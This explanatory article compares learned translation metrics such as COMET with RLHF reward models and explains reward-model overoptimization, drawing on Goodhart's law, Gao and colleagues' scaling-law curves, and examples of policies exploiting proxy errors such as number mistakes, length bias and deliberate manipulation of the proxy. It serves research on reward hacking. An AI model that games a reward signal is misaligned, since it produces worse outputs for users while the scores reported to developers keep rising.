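# Learned translation metrics as reward models, and what they show about overoptimization in RLHF

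## What are learned translation metrics, reward models and overoptimization?

A learned translation metric is a machine-learning model that predicts how human raters would score a translation. Researchers train it on human ratings, then use it to compare translation systems without hiring raters each time. A reward model similarly predicts how people would judge a chatbot's responses. Developers train it on people's choices between responses, then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Overoptimization happens when a developer optimizes a system so heavily for high scores that the scores keep rising while the quality of the output falls.

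Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that researchers working on reward models and on evaluation metrics are largely doing the same task but seldom read each other's work. In his citation analysis, fewer than 10% of the papers cited came from the other area. Translation researchers were training systems against automatic scores in 2016, a year before the paper that introduced reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), so they have had longer to see what goes wrong.

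### How people rate translations

A sentence has many correct translations, and raters often have to weigh an awkward phrase in one against a slight inaccuracy in another. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs yearly competitions between translation systems and collects human ratings of the entries. From 2017, its raters used a form of direct assessment (DA), giving each translation a single score from 0 to 100. WMT has since moved to other protocols, but DA scores remain the most plentiful training data for learned metrics, according to *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

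Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) requires more work from the rater, who is usually a professional translator. The rater marks every error in the text, gives it a category such as accuracy or fluency, and grades its severity. A formula then turns the marks into a score. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) proposed a version in *Experts, Errors, and Context* that adds 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error and 0.1 for a minor punctuation error. A passage too garbled to analyse scores 25, the worst possible score, and a perfect one scores 0.

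Human ratings are themselves measurements, some of them poor, and the choice of protocol can overturn a result. In 2020, WMT's crowd workers rated a human translator's Chinese–English translation last of nine. When Freitag and colleagues had professional translators rate the same test set with MQM, that translation came second of ten, behind only another human one. Most automatic metrics agreed with the MQM ranking better than the crowd workers did.

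### From counting words to predicting ratings

For years researchers avoided the cost of raters by using BLEU, which scores a translation by its word overlap with a reference, a human translation of the same source. *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) explains the calculation. It uses the share of the translation's words that also occur in the reference, and the same share for sequences of two, three and four words. Repeats are capped so that repeating a phrase doesn't raise the score. BLEU is the geometric mean of the four shares, multiplied by a penalty if the translation is shorter than the reference.

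Its designers meant BLEU for whole test sets, but one sentence is enough to show the weakness. Suppose the source is the German instruction *Nehmen Sie höchstens 3 Tabletten am Tag* and the reference is *Take no more than 3 tablets a day*. The mistranslation *Take no more than 8 tablets a day* shares 7 of its 8 words with the reference, 5 of its 7 two-word sequences, 3 of 6 three-word sequences and 1 of 5 four-word sequences:

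$$\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\times\tfrac{5}{7}\times\tfrac{3}{6}\times\tfrac{1}{5}\right)^{1/4} = 0.5$$

*Take at most 3 tablets daily* is correct, but it shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so its score is 0.

This was not obvious from early results. Papineni and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.99 between word overlap and the ratings of judges who read only English, but they tested only five sets of translations, two of them by humans. As machine translation improved and became less word-for-word, overlap became a worse guide to quality, and researchers turned to models trained on human ratings.

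COMET, the best known of these, takes in the source, the translation and the reference, and puts out one number. In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) built it on a pretrained multilingual language model, which converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. COMET compares the three vectors to produce the score. Its developers fitted it to several kinds of human rating, including DA and MQM. On pairs of English–German translations that raters had clearly separated, the best version reached a rank agreement of 0.427, against 0.248 for BLEU. This means COMET put about 71% of pairs in the raters' order, and BLEU about 62%.

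By 2022 the case against BLEU was strong enough that *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022) had "Stop Using BLEU" in its subtitle. BLEU came last of 13 reference-based metrics in the paper's ranking, and two learned metrics, MetricX and a newer version of COMET, came top.

Quality estimation (QE) scores a translation without a reference. A QE version of COMET takes only the source and the translation as input. A new document has no reference translation, so a developer who wants to choose between translations of it must either use QE or find a substitute for the reference.

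### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF has three steps: collect preferences, train a reward model on them, and optimize the language model against it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to produce InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The researchers hired 40 contractors to indicate which they preferred among several outputs for the same prompt. They then trained a reward model to predict those preferences. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs one score. Finally, they ran a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO, which generates responses, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

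The model that generates the text is called the policy, and the same model before optimization is the base policy. InstructGPT's base policy was a version of GPT-3 that the researchers had already trained on demonstrations written by people. Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure mostly captures the preferences of their contractors and of the researchers who instructed them.

### Three ways to optimize a score

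Best-of-n is a simpler way than reinforcement learning to get higher-scoring outputs. It draws n outputs from the policy, scores each, and keeps the one with the highest score. Translation researchers call this reranking or QE decoding.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a reference-based metric to choose a translation when no reference exists. The translation system draws a set of samples, and each sample serves as both a candidate and a stand-in reference for the others. The metric scores every candidate against every stand-in, which takes about 10,000 comparisons per sentence with 100 samples. MBR selects the candidate with the highest average score, which is the one the metric rates as most similar to the other translations the system might have produced.

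Best-of-n and MBR decoding select among the policy's outputs without changing the policy, whereas training changes the policy so that it produces high-scoring outputs without selection.

To say how far any of these has gone, RLHF researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy π and the base policy π₀. For a given prompt x and possible outputs y,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

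The KL divergence is zero when the two policies behave identically, and it is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. If the base policy produces some translation a quarter of the time and the optimized policy always produces it, the divergence is log 4, or about 1.39 nats. For best-of-n, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Developers who train with reinforcement learning often subtract a KL penalty, a term proportional to the divergence, from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point.

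### Four candidates for one sentence

In the tablets example, a translation system might produce four candidate translations. The scores below are invented, and the metric and the human raters use the same 0–100 scale.

| Candidate | Metric score | Human score | Metric minus human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Take at most 3 tablets daily. | 78 | 95 | −17 |
| B. Take no more than 8 tablets a day. | 82 | 30 | +52 |
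| C. You take at the most 3 tablets on the day. | 50 | 70 | −20 |
| D. Take at most 3 tablets. | 30 | 45 | −15 |

The metric is off by 26 points on average, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. This ordinary metric error does no harm here if you only want to know how good the system is, because the errors cancel and the metric and human scores both average 60.

Best-of-4 selects B, which has the highest metric score because it reads well, even though it has the wrong number. Compared with picking a candidate at random, this raises the metric score from 60 to 82 and lowers the human score from 60 to 30. The metric hasn't changed, but selecting the highest score favors outputs that the metric overrates. Its errors average to zero across the four candidates, but its score for B is 52 points too high.

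Selecting from more outputs makes this worse. Suppose the system gets a number wrong in 5% of its outputs, and the metric always gives such an output the highest score. A randomly chosen output has a wrong number 5% of the time, but the best-of-4 output has one about 19% of the time, and the best-of-100 output about 99%.

Real metrics have a milder form of this blind spot. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) ran MBR decoding on about 1,000 sentences in each direction between German and English, with 100 samples per sentence. For a sentence about a musician who left his band in 1970, COMET selected a fluent translation that gave the year as 1980. Genuine number errors affected 4.4% of numbers when BLEU selected the translations, 7.2% with a COMET model trained on DA scores and 16.6% with one trained on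 MQM scores. The researchers found the cause by deliberately introducing errors into good translations. Altering a number lowered the DA-trained model's score by 0.037 on average, while the same kind of change to an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.232.

Beam search, the ordinary decoding method, produced the fewest number mismatches of all the methods Amrhein and Sennrich tried. It searches for the translation to which the system assigns the highest probability and doesn't use a metric. A researcher who used COMET only to score beam search output might never have noticed the problem, though Amrhein and Sennrich warn that number errors may be more common in unfamiliar domains and in languages with little training data. Their experiments cover one language pair and COMET models from 2020 and 2021, so the percentages are weak evidence about current metrics.

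### Goodhart's law

In the tablet example, the metric score is the proxy, the quantity someone optimizes, and the human score is the gold, the measure taken to represent true quality. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", a remark that *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Overoptimization is a case of this law in which the measure is a trained model. The gold score usually rises with the proxy at first, then levels off and falls.

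The law does not say how bad the damage will be. That depends on the errors. Write the proxy score as S = Q + E, quality plus an independent error that averages zero. If both follow a normal distribution, and μ is the average quality, then the expected quality of an output with score s is

$$\mathbb{E}[Q\mid S=s]=\mu+(s-\mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

When quality and error vary equally, an output that scores 20 points above average is expected to be 10 points better than average, with error accounting for the other 10. Gao and colleagues, who derive this result, call the shortfall regressional Goodhart, after a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. A higher score still means higher expected quality, so this effect alone can never make quality fall.

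Quality falls only when the errors are of a different kind. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum and finds only a very weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. When extreme errors are common enough to give the errors a heavier tail than quality, higher scores go with lower quality among the top-scoring outputs. Candidate B has an error of this kind, rare and very large.

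Optimization can also push a system toward kinds of output for which the proxy was never accurate. Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart, and Gao and colleagues attribute the declines they measured mainly to it. They give the example of a reward model that was trained on data in which longer answers were always better, and that keeps rewarding length long after extra length has stopped helping. Translation metrics have similar gaps because their training data consists mostly of real attempts to translate into the right language. When Zouhar and colleagues submitted one system's Ukrainian output as Russian, COMET scored it 0.797, compared with 0.853 for the system's actual Russian output.

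Training a metric on examples of a known weakness does not always remove the weakness. Amrhein and Sennrich suspected that number errors were too rare in COMET's training data, so they retrained it with some 61,000 artificial examples of wrong numbers and names, each with a lowered score. The retrained model let fewer wrong numbers through than before, but selecting translations with BLEU still let fewer through than the retrained model did.

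## Is a translation metric the same kind of model as a reward model?

Developers build reward models in nearly the same way as COMET, so they should expect similar blind spots. In both cases, they take a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, have it output a single number, and train it on human judgments. The two differ mostly in the loss function, the formula that training minimizes, and in how many kinds of task one model has to judge.

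### Construction and inputs

Rei and colleagues built COMET on XLM-RoBERTa, a model pretrained to fill in missing words. XLM-RoBERTa produces vectors for the source, the translation and the reference. COMET compares the translation's vector with each of the other two by multiplying them element by element and taking the absolute differences. A small neural network turns the results into a score.

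Ouyang and colleagues started from the version of GPT-3 they had trained on demonstrations. They removed its last layer, which assigns a probability to every possible next word, and trained the model to output one number instead. Their reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the chatbot had 175 billion, because a smaller one saved computing power and training the largest reward models could be unstable.

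| | COMET (regression version) | InstructGPT's reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | XLM-RoBERTa | GPT-3, after training on demonstrations |
| Input | Source, translation, reference | Prompt, response |
| Output | One number | One number |
| Human data | Scores for single translations | Rankings of 4 to 9 responses |
| Loss | Squared error | Bradley–Terry |

The two models' inputs are more similar than they appear in the table. A source sentence is a kind of prompt and its translation is a kind of response, so a QE metric takes the same two inputs as a reward model.

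They differ more in the range of tasks they evaluate. A translation metric evaluates one task, and translators broadly agree on what counts as an error. Gehrmann points out that a reward model must also evaluate, for example, whether a chatbot was right to refuse a request, which depends on the policies of the company that runs it. The standard can change even within one project. Ouyang and colleagues had their raters put helpfulness first when producing training data, then put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

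### Ratings and preferences

A rating contains information that a preference lacks. If a rater scores two translations 95 and 30, we can tell which one the rater preferred. But the preference alone doesn't show whether the better translation was any good.

Human ratings are noisy in both fields. The raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. For MQM ratings of translations, *ReMedy* (Tan and Monz, 2025) cites rank correlations between raters of 0.2 to 0.45, which would mean agreement on about 60% to 72% of pairs if there were no ties. The tasks are too different for a close comparison.

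### The two losses

Write r(x, y) for the score that a model gives to output y for input x. To train a metric on ratings, developers usually minimize the squared error between the score and the human rating h:

$$L_{\text{sq}} = \big(r(x,y)-h\big)^2$$

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers one output to another depend only on the gap between their scores:

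$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. If raters preferred y₊ to y₋, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that preference:

$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_+)-r(x,y_-)\big)$$

Take two of the tablet translations from the previous section, with all scores divided by 10. Candidate A, *Take at most 3 tablets daily*, has a model score of 7.8 and a human rating of 9.5. Candidate B, which says 8 tablets, has a model score of 8.2 and a human rating of 3.0. The average squared error is

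$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(7.8-9.5)^2+(8.2-3.0)^2\big]=\tfrac{1}{2}(2.89+27.04)\approx 15.0$$

Nearly all of this comes from the score for B, which is 5.2 points too high. For the Bradley–Terry loss, the raters preferred A, and the gap in A's favor is 7.8 − 8.2 = −0.4:

$$-\log\sigma(-0.4)=-\log 0.40\approx 0.91$$

Lowering B's score to 6.8 would put the pair in the right order and cut the Bradley–Terry loss to 0.31. The squared error would still be 8.7, because 6.8 is far too high a score for a translation that could cause an overdose.

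### The missing zero point

Adding 5 to both original scores makes them 12.8 and 13.2. The average squared error rises from 15.0 to 57.5, but the Bradley–Terry loss stays at 0.91 because the gap between the scores is still −0.4.

This holds in general. Suppose a developer adds some amount c(x) to the scores of all outputs for prompt x, and a different amount for every other prompt. The amount cancels in every comparison:

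$$\big[r(x,y_+)+c(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y_-)+c(x)\big]=r(x,y_+)-r(x,y_-)$$

Preferences between responses to the same prompt therefore can't determine c(x), however many of them the developer collects. Ratings can. If r(x, y) is already the average human rating of y, the same shift raises the expected squared error by exactly c(x)²:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r+c-h)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(r-h)^2\big]+c^2$$

Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed this by shifting all rewards so that human-written demonstrations scored zero on average. This sets one constant for the whole dataset but leaves the constants for individual prompts undetermined.

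This makes no difference to best-of-n, since all the candidates answer the same prompt, or to which policy has the highest average reward, since the policy can't choose its prompts. It matters when someone compares scores across prompts, as translation researchers often do. *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* (Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) used a QE version of COMET to score the 4.5 million sentence pairs in an English–German training set, and kept the best 500,000. Ordinary training on this subset gave a higher BLEU score than training on the full set (35.5 against 35.0), while a random subset gave a lower one (34.4). Filtering like this assumes that scores for different source sentences are on one scale, which squared error gives a reason to expect but the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't.

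### Metrics built as reward models

Translation researchers have also trained metrics on comparisons. The version of COMET that did best in the English–German test described earlier was a ranking model. Rei and colleagues trained it to place the better translation's vector closer to the source and the reference than the worse translation's vector. It beat two regression versions on seven of the eight language pairs with English as the source. But the three models were trained on different data, and only the ranking model's data came from earlier rounds of the competition that supplied the test. *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020), from the company that developed COMET, still uses both ranking and regression, and adds a regression version that predicts DA scores directly.

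Tan and Monz trained a metric, ReMedy, with the Bradley–Terry loss. They took pairs of translations of the same source from WMT data and treated the one with the higher human rating as preferred. Inside the loss, they also subtracted the difference between the two human ratings from the gap between the metric's two scores, so a pair with very different ratings needs a wider score gap to reach the same loss.

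With the plain Bradley–Terry loss, ReMedy's scores grew too large, averaging 17.2 with a standard deviation of 5.4. Tan and Monz added a penalty on scores above 3 or below −3, which brought the average down to 1.3. ReMedy's accuracy, averaged over comparisons of whole systems and of single sentences, rose from 65.9% to 72.9%.

Raising all the scores equally doesn't change the loss, so their explanation of the runaway, that raising all the scores lowers the loss, can't be right as stated. Widening the gap between two correctly ordered scores does lower the loss, from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.007 at a gap of 5. Training can therefore keep widening the gaps within pairs that the model already orders correctly, and the loss doesn't constrain the average score.

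Tan and Monz suspected that translation was especially prone to this because two translations of a sentence often differ only slightly. But chatbot developers have had similar trouble. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), an account of training a Chinese chatbot, reports large swings in the reward model's scores during training. The developers added a term to the loss that resembles L2 regularization, a standard penalty on large values.

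### Which works better?

ReMedy did better than COMET-22-DA, a regression metric built on the same pretrained model. On WMT's 2022 data, ReMedy put 85.8% of pairs of translation systems in the same order as human raters, compared with 82.8% for COMET-22-DA. On single sentences, the figures were 55.4% and 54.5%. COMET-22-DA is an existing metric with its own training recipe, so the difference in loss may not explain the whole gap.

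*PEAR* (2026) makes a tighter comparison, between two QE metrics trained on the same data with the same pretrained model and settings. The PEAR metric, trained on differences between human ratings, takes a source and two translations together and predicts how much better one translation is than the other. The ordinary metric scores one translation at a time. On WMT's 2024 data, PEAR's average agreement with human raters was 69.4%, compared with 68.6% for the ordinary metric. With a pretrained model about six times larger, the figures were 69.8% and 69.0%.

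The gain is small but consistent, and PEAR achieves it without the Bradley–Terry loss. Its loss penalizes errors in the predicted difference, much as squared error does, so the model has to learn how large the difference is in rating points. The loss still doesn't fix the zero point of the scale, and PEAR's developers warn against reading its score for a single translation as a measure of quality.

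An earlier experiment favored ratings over pairwise preferences. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, had students judge 800 German–English translations of sentences from TED talks. Sixteen students rated them one at a time on a five-point scale, and 14 compared the same translations in 400 pairs. Agreement between raters was about equally low in both groups (0.23 and 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect). For the ratings, it rose to 0.28 after the researchers corrected for some raters being harsher than others, a correction that has no counterpart for preferences.

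The researchers then trained one reward model on the ratings with squared error and another on the preferences with the Bradley–Terry loss. They tested both by correlating the rewards with the number of edits needed to turn a translation into the reference. A good reward model should give lower rewards to translations that need more edits. The correlation was −0.22 for the model trained on ratings and −0.13 for the one trained on preferences. The researchers then used each model's rewards to train a translation system, which raised BLEU from 27.0 to 28.1 with ratings and to 27.8 with preferences.

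This is weak evidence, because the samples were tiny and no human judged the final translations. It also conflicts less with ReMedy and PEAR than it seems. In both projects, the human data were ratings, which the researchers later converted into pairs. WMT data suits this because it contains many systems' translations of each sentence, and ten rated translations give 45 pairs. Kreutzer and colleagues instead asked people to compare translations directly, and had only one pair per sentence.

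Together, the results suggest collecting ratings and then training on the differences between them. RLHF developers usually collect only preferences, and Gehrmann suspects that they are missing out on the benefits of continuous scores. However, *PEAR* cites more recent studies that found raters are more consistent when they compare two translations directly.

### Using one in place of the other

If the two are the same kind of model, a reward model should be usable as a metric. Tan and Monz tested this with Skywork-RM, a general-purpose reward model with 8 billion parameters. It was trained on 80,000 preference pairs about chat, mathematics, coding and safety, at least 1,000 of which mentioned translation. On the 2022 data, it ordered 80.7% of system pairs correctly, about two points behind COMET-22-DA, which has a sixteenth of the parameters. On single sentences, it was almost five points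 behind. It did better on the 2023 data, where its overall average of 73.0% put it between two large specialized metrics, MetricX-23 (72.7%) and XCOMET (73.6%). On the 2024 data, it came last of eight. A general reward model can judge translations, but a specialized metric is usually better and much smaller.

RewardBench-M, a reward-model benchmark, includes pairs of translations, and the task is to pick the one that human raters scored higher. Random guessing would get 50%. On the harder pairs, Gehrmann compared CometKiwi, a 550-million-parameter QE metric from 2022, with the two language models that had done best, GPT-4o and Aya Expanse 32B.

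| Direction | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 61% | 69% | 68% |
| English to Chinese | 80% | 79% | 86% |
| German to English | 71% | 62% | 59% |
| Chinese to English | 77% | 76% | 59% |

On translations from English, CometKiwi was clearly best into Chinese and almost level with the leader into German. It came last on translations into English from both languages, and it averaged 68% over the four directions, against about 72% for each of the language models. The benchmark paper had concluded that hard translations call for more sophisticated methods. Gehrmann answers that such methods already exist, but his results support this only for translation out of English.

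The comparison is also less direct than the one with Skywork-RM, because GPT-4o and Aya Expanse are general chatbots from 2024 that developers can prompt to act as judges, not reward models that output a single number.

Metrics can also supply the reward in training. After filtering their data, Ramos and colleagues trained a translation system with PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT, and tried BLEU, COMET and the QE version of COMET as rewards. They also used these metrics at inference time to select among 100 candidate translations. The table shows their English–German results with the QE version as the reward.

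| Method | QE score | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 42.0 | 85.5 | 35.5 |
| PPO training | 44.7 | 86.7 | 36.0 |
| Best of 100 | 53.8 | 87.1 | 31.5 |

PPO training brought small gains on all three metrics. Its BLEU score was slightly higher than when BLEU was the reward (35.6). Best-of-100 raised the QE score more than four times as much as PPO did but lowered BLEU by four points, which Ramos and colleagues read as a possible sign of overfitting. Without human ratings, it's hard to know whether those translations were worse or merely worded less like the reference.

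ReMedy has had an easier test as a reward model. Tan and Monz used it to score three existing translations of each source: a human reference, one by GPT-4 and one by ALMA-13B, an open translation model. They then trained ALMA-13B to favor the translations that scored well. The resulting system beat one they had trained the same way with XCOMET's scores, by 1.2 BLEU points on the 2022 test set and by 0.1 to 0.4 points on four learned metrics. They again used no human raters. The test was easier because ReMedy only had to rank a fixed set of translations, so the system could not find new outputs that ReMedy overrates.

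PEAR also suits another method, MBR decoding, which compares candidate translations with one another, because PEAR was trained to make such comparisons. COMET was trained to compare a translation with a human reference, so using another candidate as the reference is a slight misuse. Swapping the two translations should only flip the sign of PEAR's score, so half the comparisons can be skipped. Skipping them had almost no effect on the automatic scores of the selected translations.

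### Two separate literatures

Gehrmann found that fewer than 10% of citations cross between the fields, based on up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and the papers they cited. Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to other work on rewards or reinforcement learning, and 15% to 20% of those in metric papers went to other metric papers. The method is crude because it sorts cited papers into fields by words such as "metric" or "reward" in the title or abstract, so it misses relevant papers that use other words. But the pattern was stable from year to year.

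Individual papers show the same gap. Gehrmann notes that the InstructGPT paper, by Ouyang and colleagues, cites none of the earlier work on reinforcement learning for text generation. He adds that it doesn't evaluate its reward model, which is too harsh, because the paper reports that its reward models predicted the preferences of raters whose judgments weren't in the training data 69.6% of the time. Tan and Monz call ReMedy the first use of reward modeling to evaluate translations. Kreutzer and colleagues had fitted a Bradley–Terry model to human preferences between translations seven years earlier, although they used it as a training signal rather than a metric.

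Gehrmann wants the two fields to share methods and to test new models on each other's benchmarks, but he argues against merging them. One reason is that a merged field might settle on a few dominant benchmarks, and developers would then tune their models to whatever those benchmarks measure. Another is that a good reward model reflects the policies of the company that built it, so it may do badly on a public benchmark and still work well.

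His remaining reason is Goodhart's law. He says one kind of model can't replace the other, however similar they are. If a developer used the same model to train and evaluate a chatbot, the score would rise whether the answers had improved or the chatbot had merely learned to exploit the model's errors.

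## How is overoptimization measured in RLHF, and what curve does it follow?

To detect overoptimization, researchers need a second measure of quality that they don't optimize, called the gold score. They optimize a policy against the proxy reward by varying amounts and plot the gold score against the amount of optimization. In RLHF experiments, the gold score has come from either human judges or a larger model that stands in for them. When it comes from a reward model, a formula with two parameters describes its rise and fall well.

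### Human judges

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used human judgments to measure overoptimization. They trained several policies to summarize Reddit posts, using PPO against the same reward model and letting some policies move further from the base policy than others. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the summaries the original posters had written.

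Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, the labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences.

The researchers also compared their reward models with ROUGE, a word-overlap score for summaries similar to BLEU. They used best-of-n, with n up to 2,048, and drew all the candidates from the same policy. Human preference for the summaries selected with ROUGE appeared to peak at a smaller n, and at a much lower rate, than for those selected with any of the three reward models. The reward models could be optimized further than ROUGE before quality fell, which gives translation researchers some reason to expect that COMET can be optimized further than BLEU.

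Both kinds of score also became less accurate on the outputs of an optimized policy. On pairs of summaries from a policy trained only on demonstrations, ROUGE agreed with the labelers 57% of the time and the larger reward model 70%. On pairs from a policy trained with human feedback, the figures were 50% and 62%. Some of this drop probably occurred because the summaries had become harder to tell apart, since the labelers' agreement with one another also fell, from 71% to 60%.

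Stiennon and colleagues also found specific weaknesses in their reward models. They added the question "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories, where the question doesn't belong. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the altered summary higher about two-thirds of the time, and one with 6.7 billion parameters did so about a quarter of the time. The reward models also favored longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the larger model gave the edited version the higher score less than two-thirds of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

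Collecting the training comparisons for this project took thousands of labeler hours. Plotting a precise curve would take many more, because each point needs enough judgments to detect a small difference in quality.

### A reward model in place of the judges

Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by replacing the judges with a reward model. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its score as the gold score. A policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model labeled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. The researchers held back 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing.

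They then trained proxy reward models on these labels, as a developer would train a reward model on human preferences. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters; the researchers dropped two smaller ones that did little better than chance. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n in some experiments and PPO in others, and scored the outputs with both the proxy and the gold model.

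Because reward models trained on preferences have no natural zero point, the researchers shifted each model's scores so that the base policy's average score was zero. They also rescaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1. The PPO runs had no KL penalty except in one experiment, where the penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

### The two curves

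Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence from the base policy. For small changes to a policy, KL grows with the square of the size of the change, so its square root behaves more like a distance. They wrote

$$d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

and found that the gold score R followed one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

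$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

In both formulas, a larger α makes the gold score rise faster, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner. Both coefficients depend on the proxy and the optimization method, so their values can't be compared between the two formulas.

The researchers chose these formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fit, which risks fitting quirks in the data. They could test for this with the best-of-n formula, which they had chosen using results only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats). The formula accurately predicted the results of a later experiment that went up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

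The reinforcement-learning formula has weaker support. The researchers fitted it to the low-KL part of their runs and checked it against the rest, but they had already seen those runs when they chose the formula. The formula also makes the curve infinitely steep at d = 0, and they say it probably doesn't hold there. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which keeps rising roughly in proportion to d.

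To find where the gold score peaks, set the slope of each curve to zero. For best-of-n,

$$R'_{\text{bon}}(d)=\alpha-2\beta d=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R_{\text{bon}}=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning,

$$R'_{\text{RL}}(d)=\alpha-\beta-\beta\log d=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

In a hypothetical best-of-n case with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the curve peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats and an n of about 1,400.

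| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The top of this curve is very flat. Best-of-100 gets 94% of the largest possible gain with a fourteenth of the samples needed to reach the peak, and best-of-60,000 still gets 93%. The gain falls to zero only at d = 5, or 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. With these values, sampling would become too expensive for a developer long before best-of-n made the outputs worse than the base policy's.

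Reinforcement learning doesn't have this protection, because a developer can keep increasing the KL divergence by training for longer. The position of the peak is also more sensitive to β than in best-of-n. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, which are also invented values, the gold score peaks at 20 nats. Raising β by a quarter, to 0.5, moves the peak to 7.4 nats. For best-of-n, raising β by a quarter moves the peak in the table only from 6.25 nats to 4.

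Gao and colleagues found that PPO needs far more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier found that human judges rated summaries from PPO and best-of-n about equally good at the same average reward, even though PPO had moved the policy further from its starting point.

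### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

Larger proxies did better. As the number of parameters grew, β fell smoothly for both methods, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the size. For PPO, the same α fit the curves well for every proxy. A developer could therefore measure the curve for a few small reward models and estimate the peak for a larger one.

More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above it, more data raised the gold score and narrowed the gap between proxy and gold, although α and β didn't follow as clean a trend as they did for model size. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference to the gold score, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially.

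Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxy reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, whether that loss came from model size or the amount of training data. They found weak evidence for this. If this were true, testing a reward model on held-out comparisons would be enough to predict how much optimization it could withstand, without running the optimization.

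"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The researchers thought the larger policy might exploit the proxy's errors sooner, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same too. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less. Two policy sizes are weak evidence for how much larger models would behave.

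### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects has four types, and Gao and colleagues suggest where each would appear in their curves.

| Type | What goes wrong | Where it would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High proxy scores are partly luck | α is lower than the slope of the proxy score |
| Extremal | Outputs become unlike those the proxy was trained on | β |
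| Causal | The proxy rewards something that accompanies quality but doesn't produce it | As for regressional |
| Adversarial | The policy deliberately manipulates the proxy | Nowhere in these experiments |

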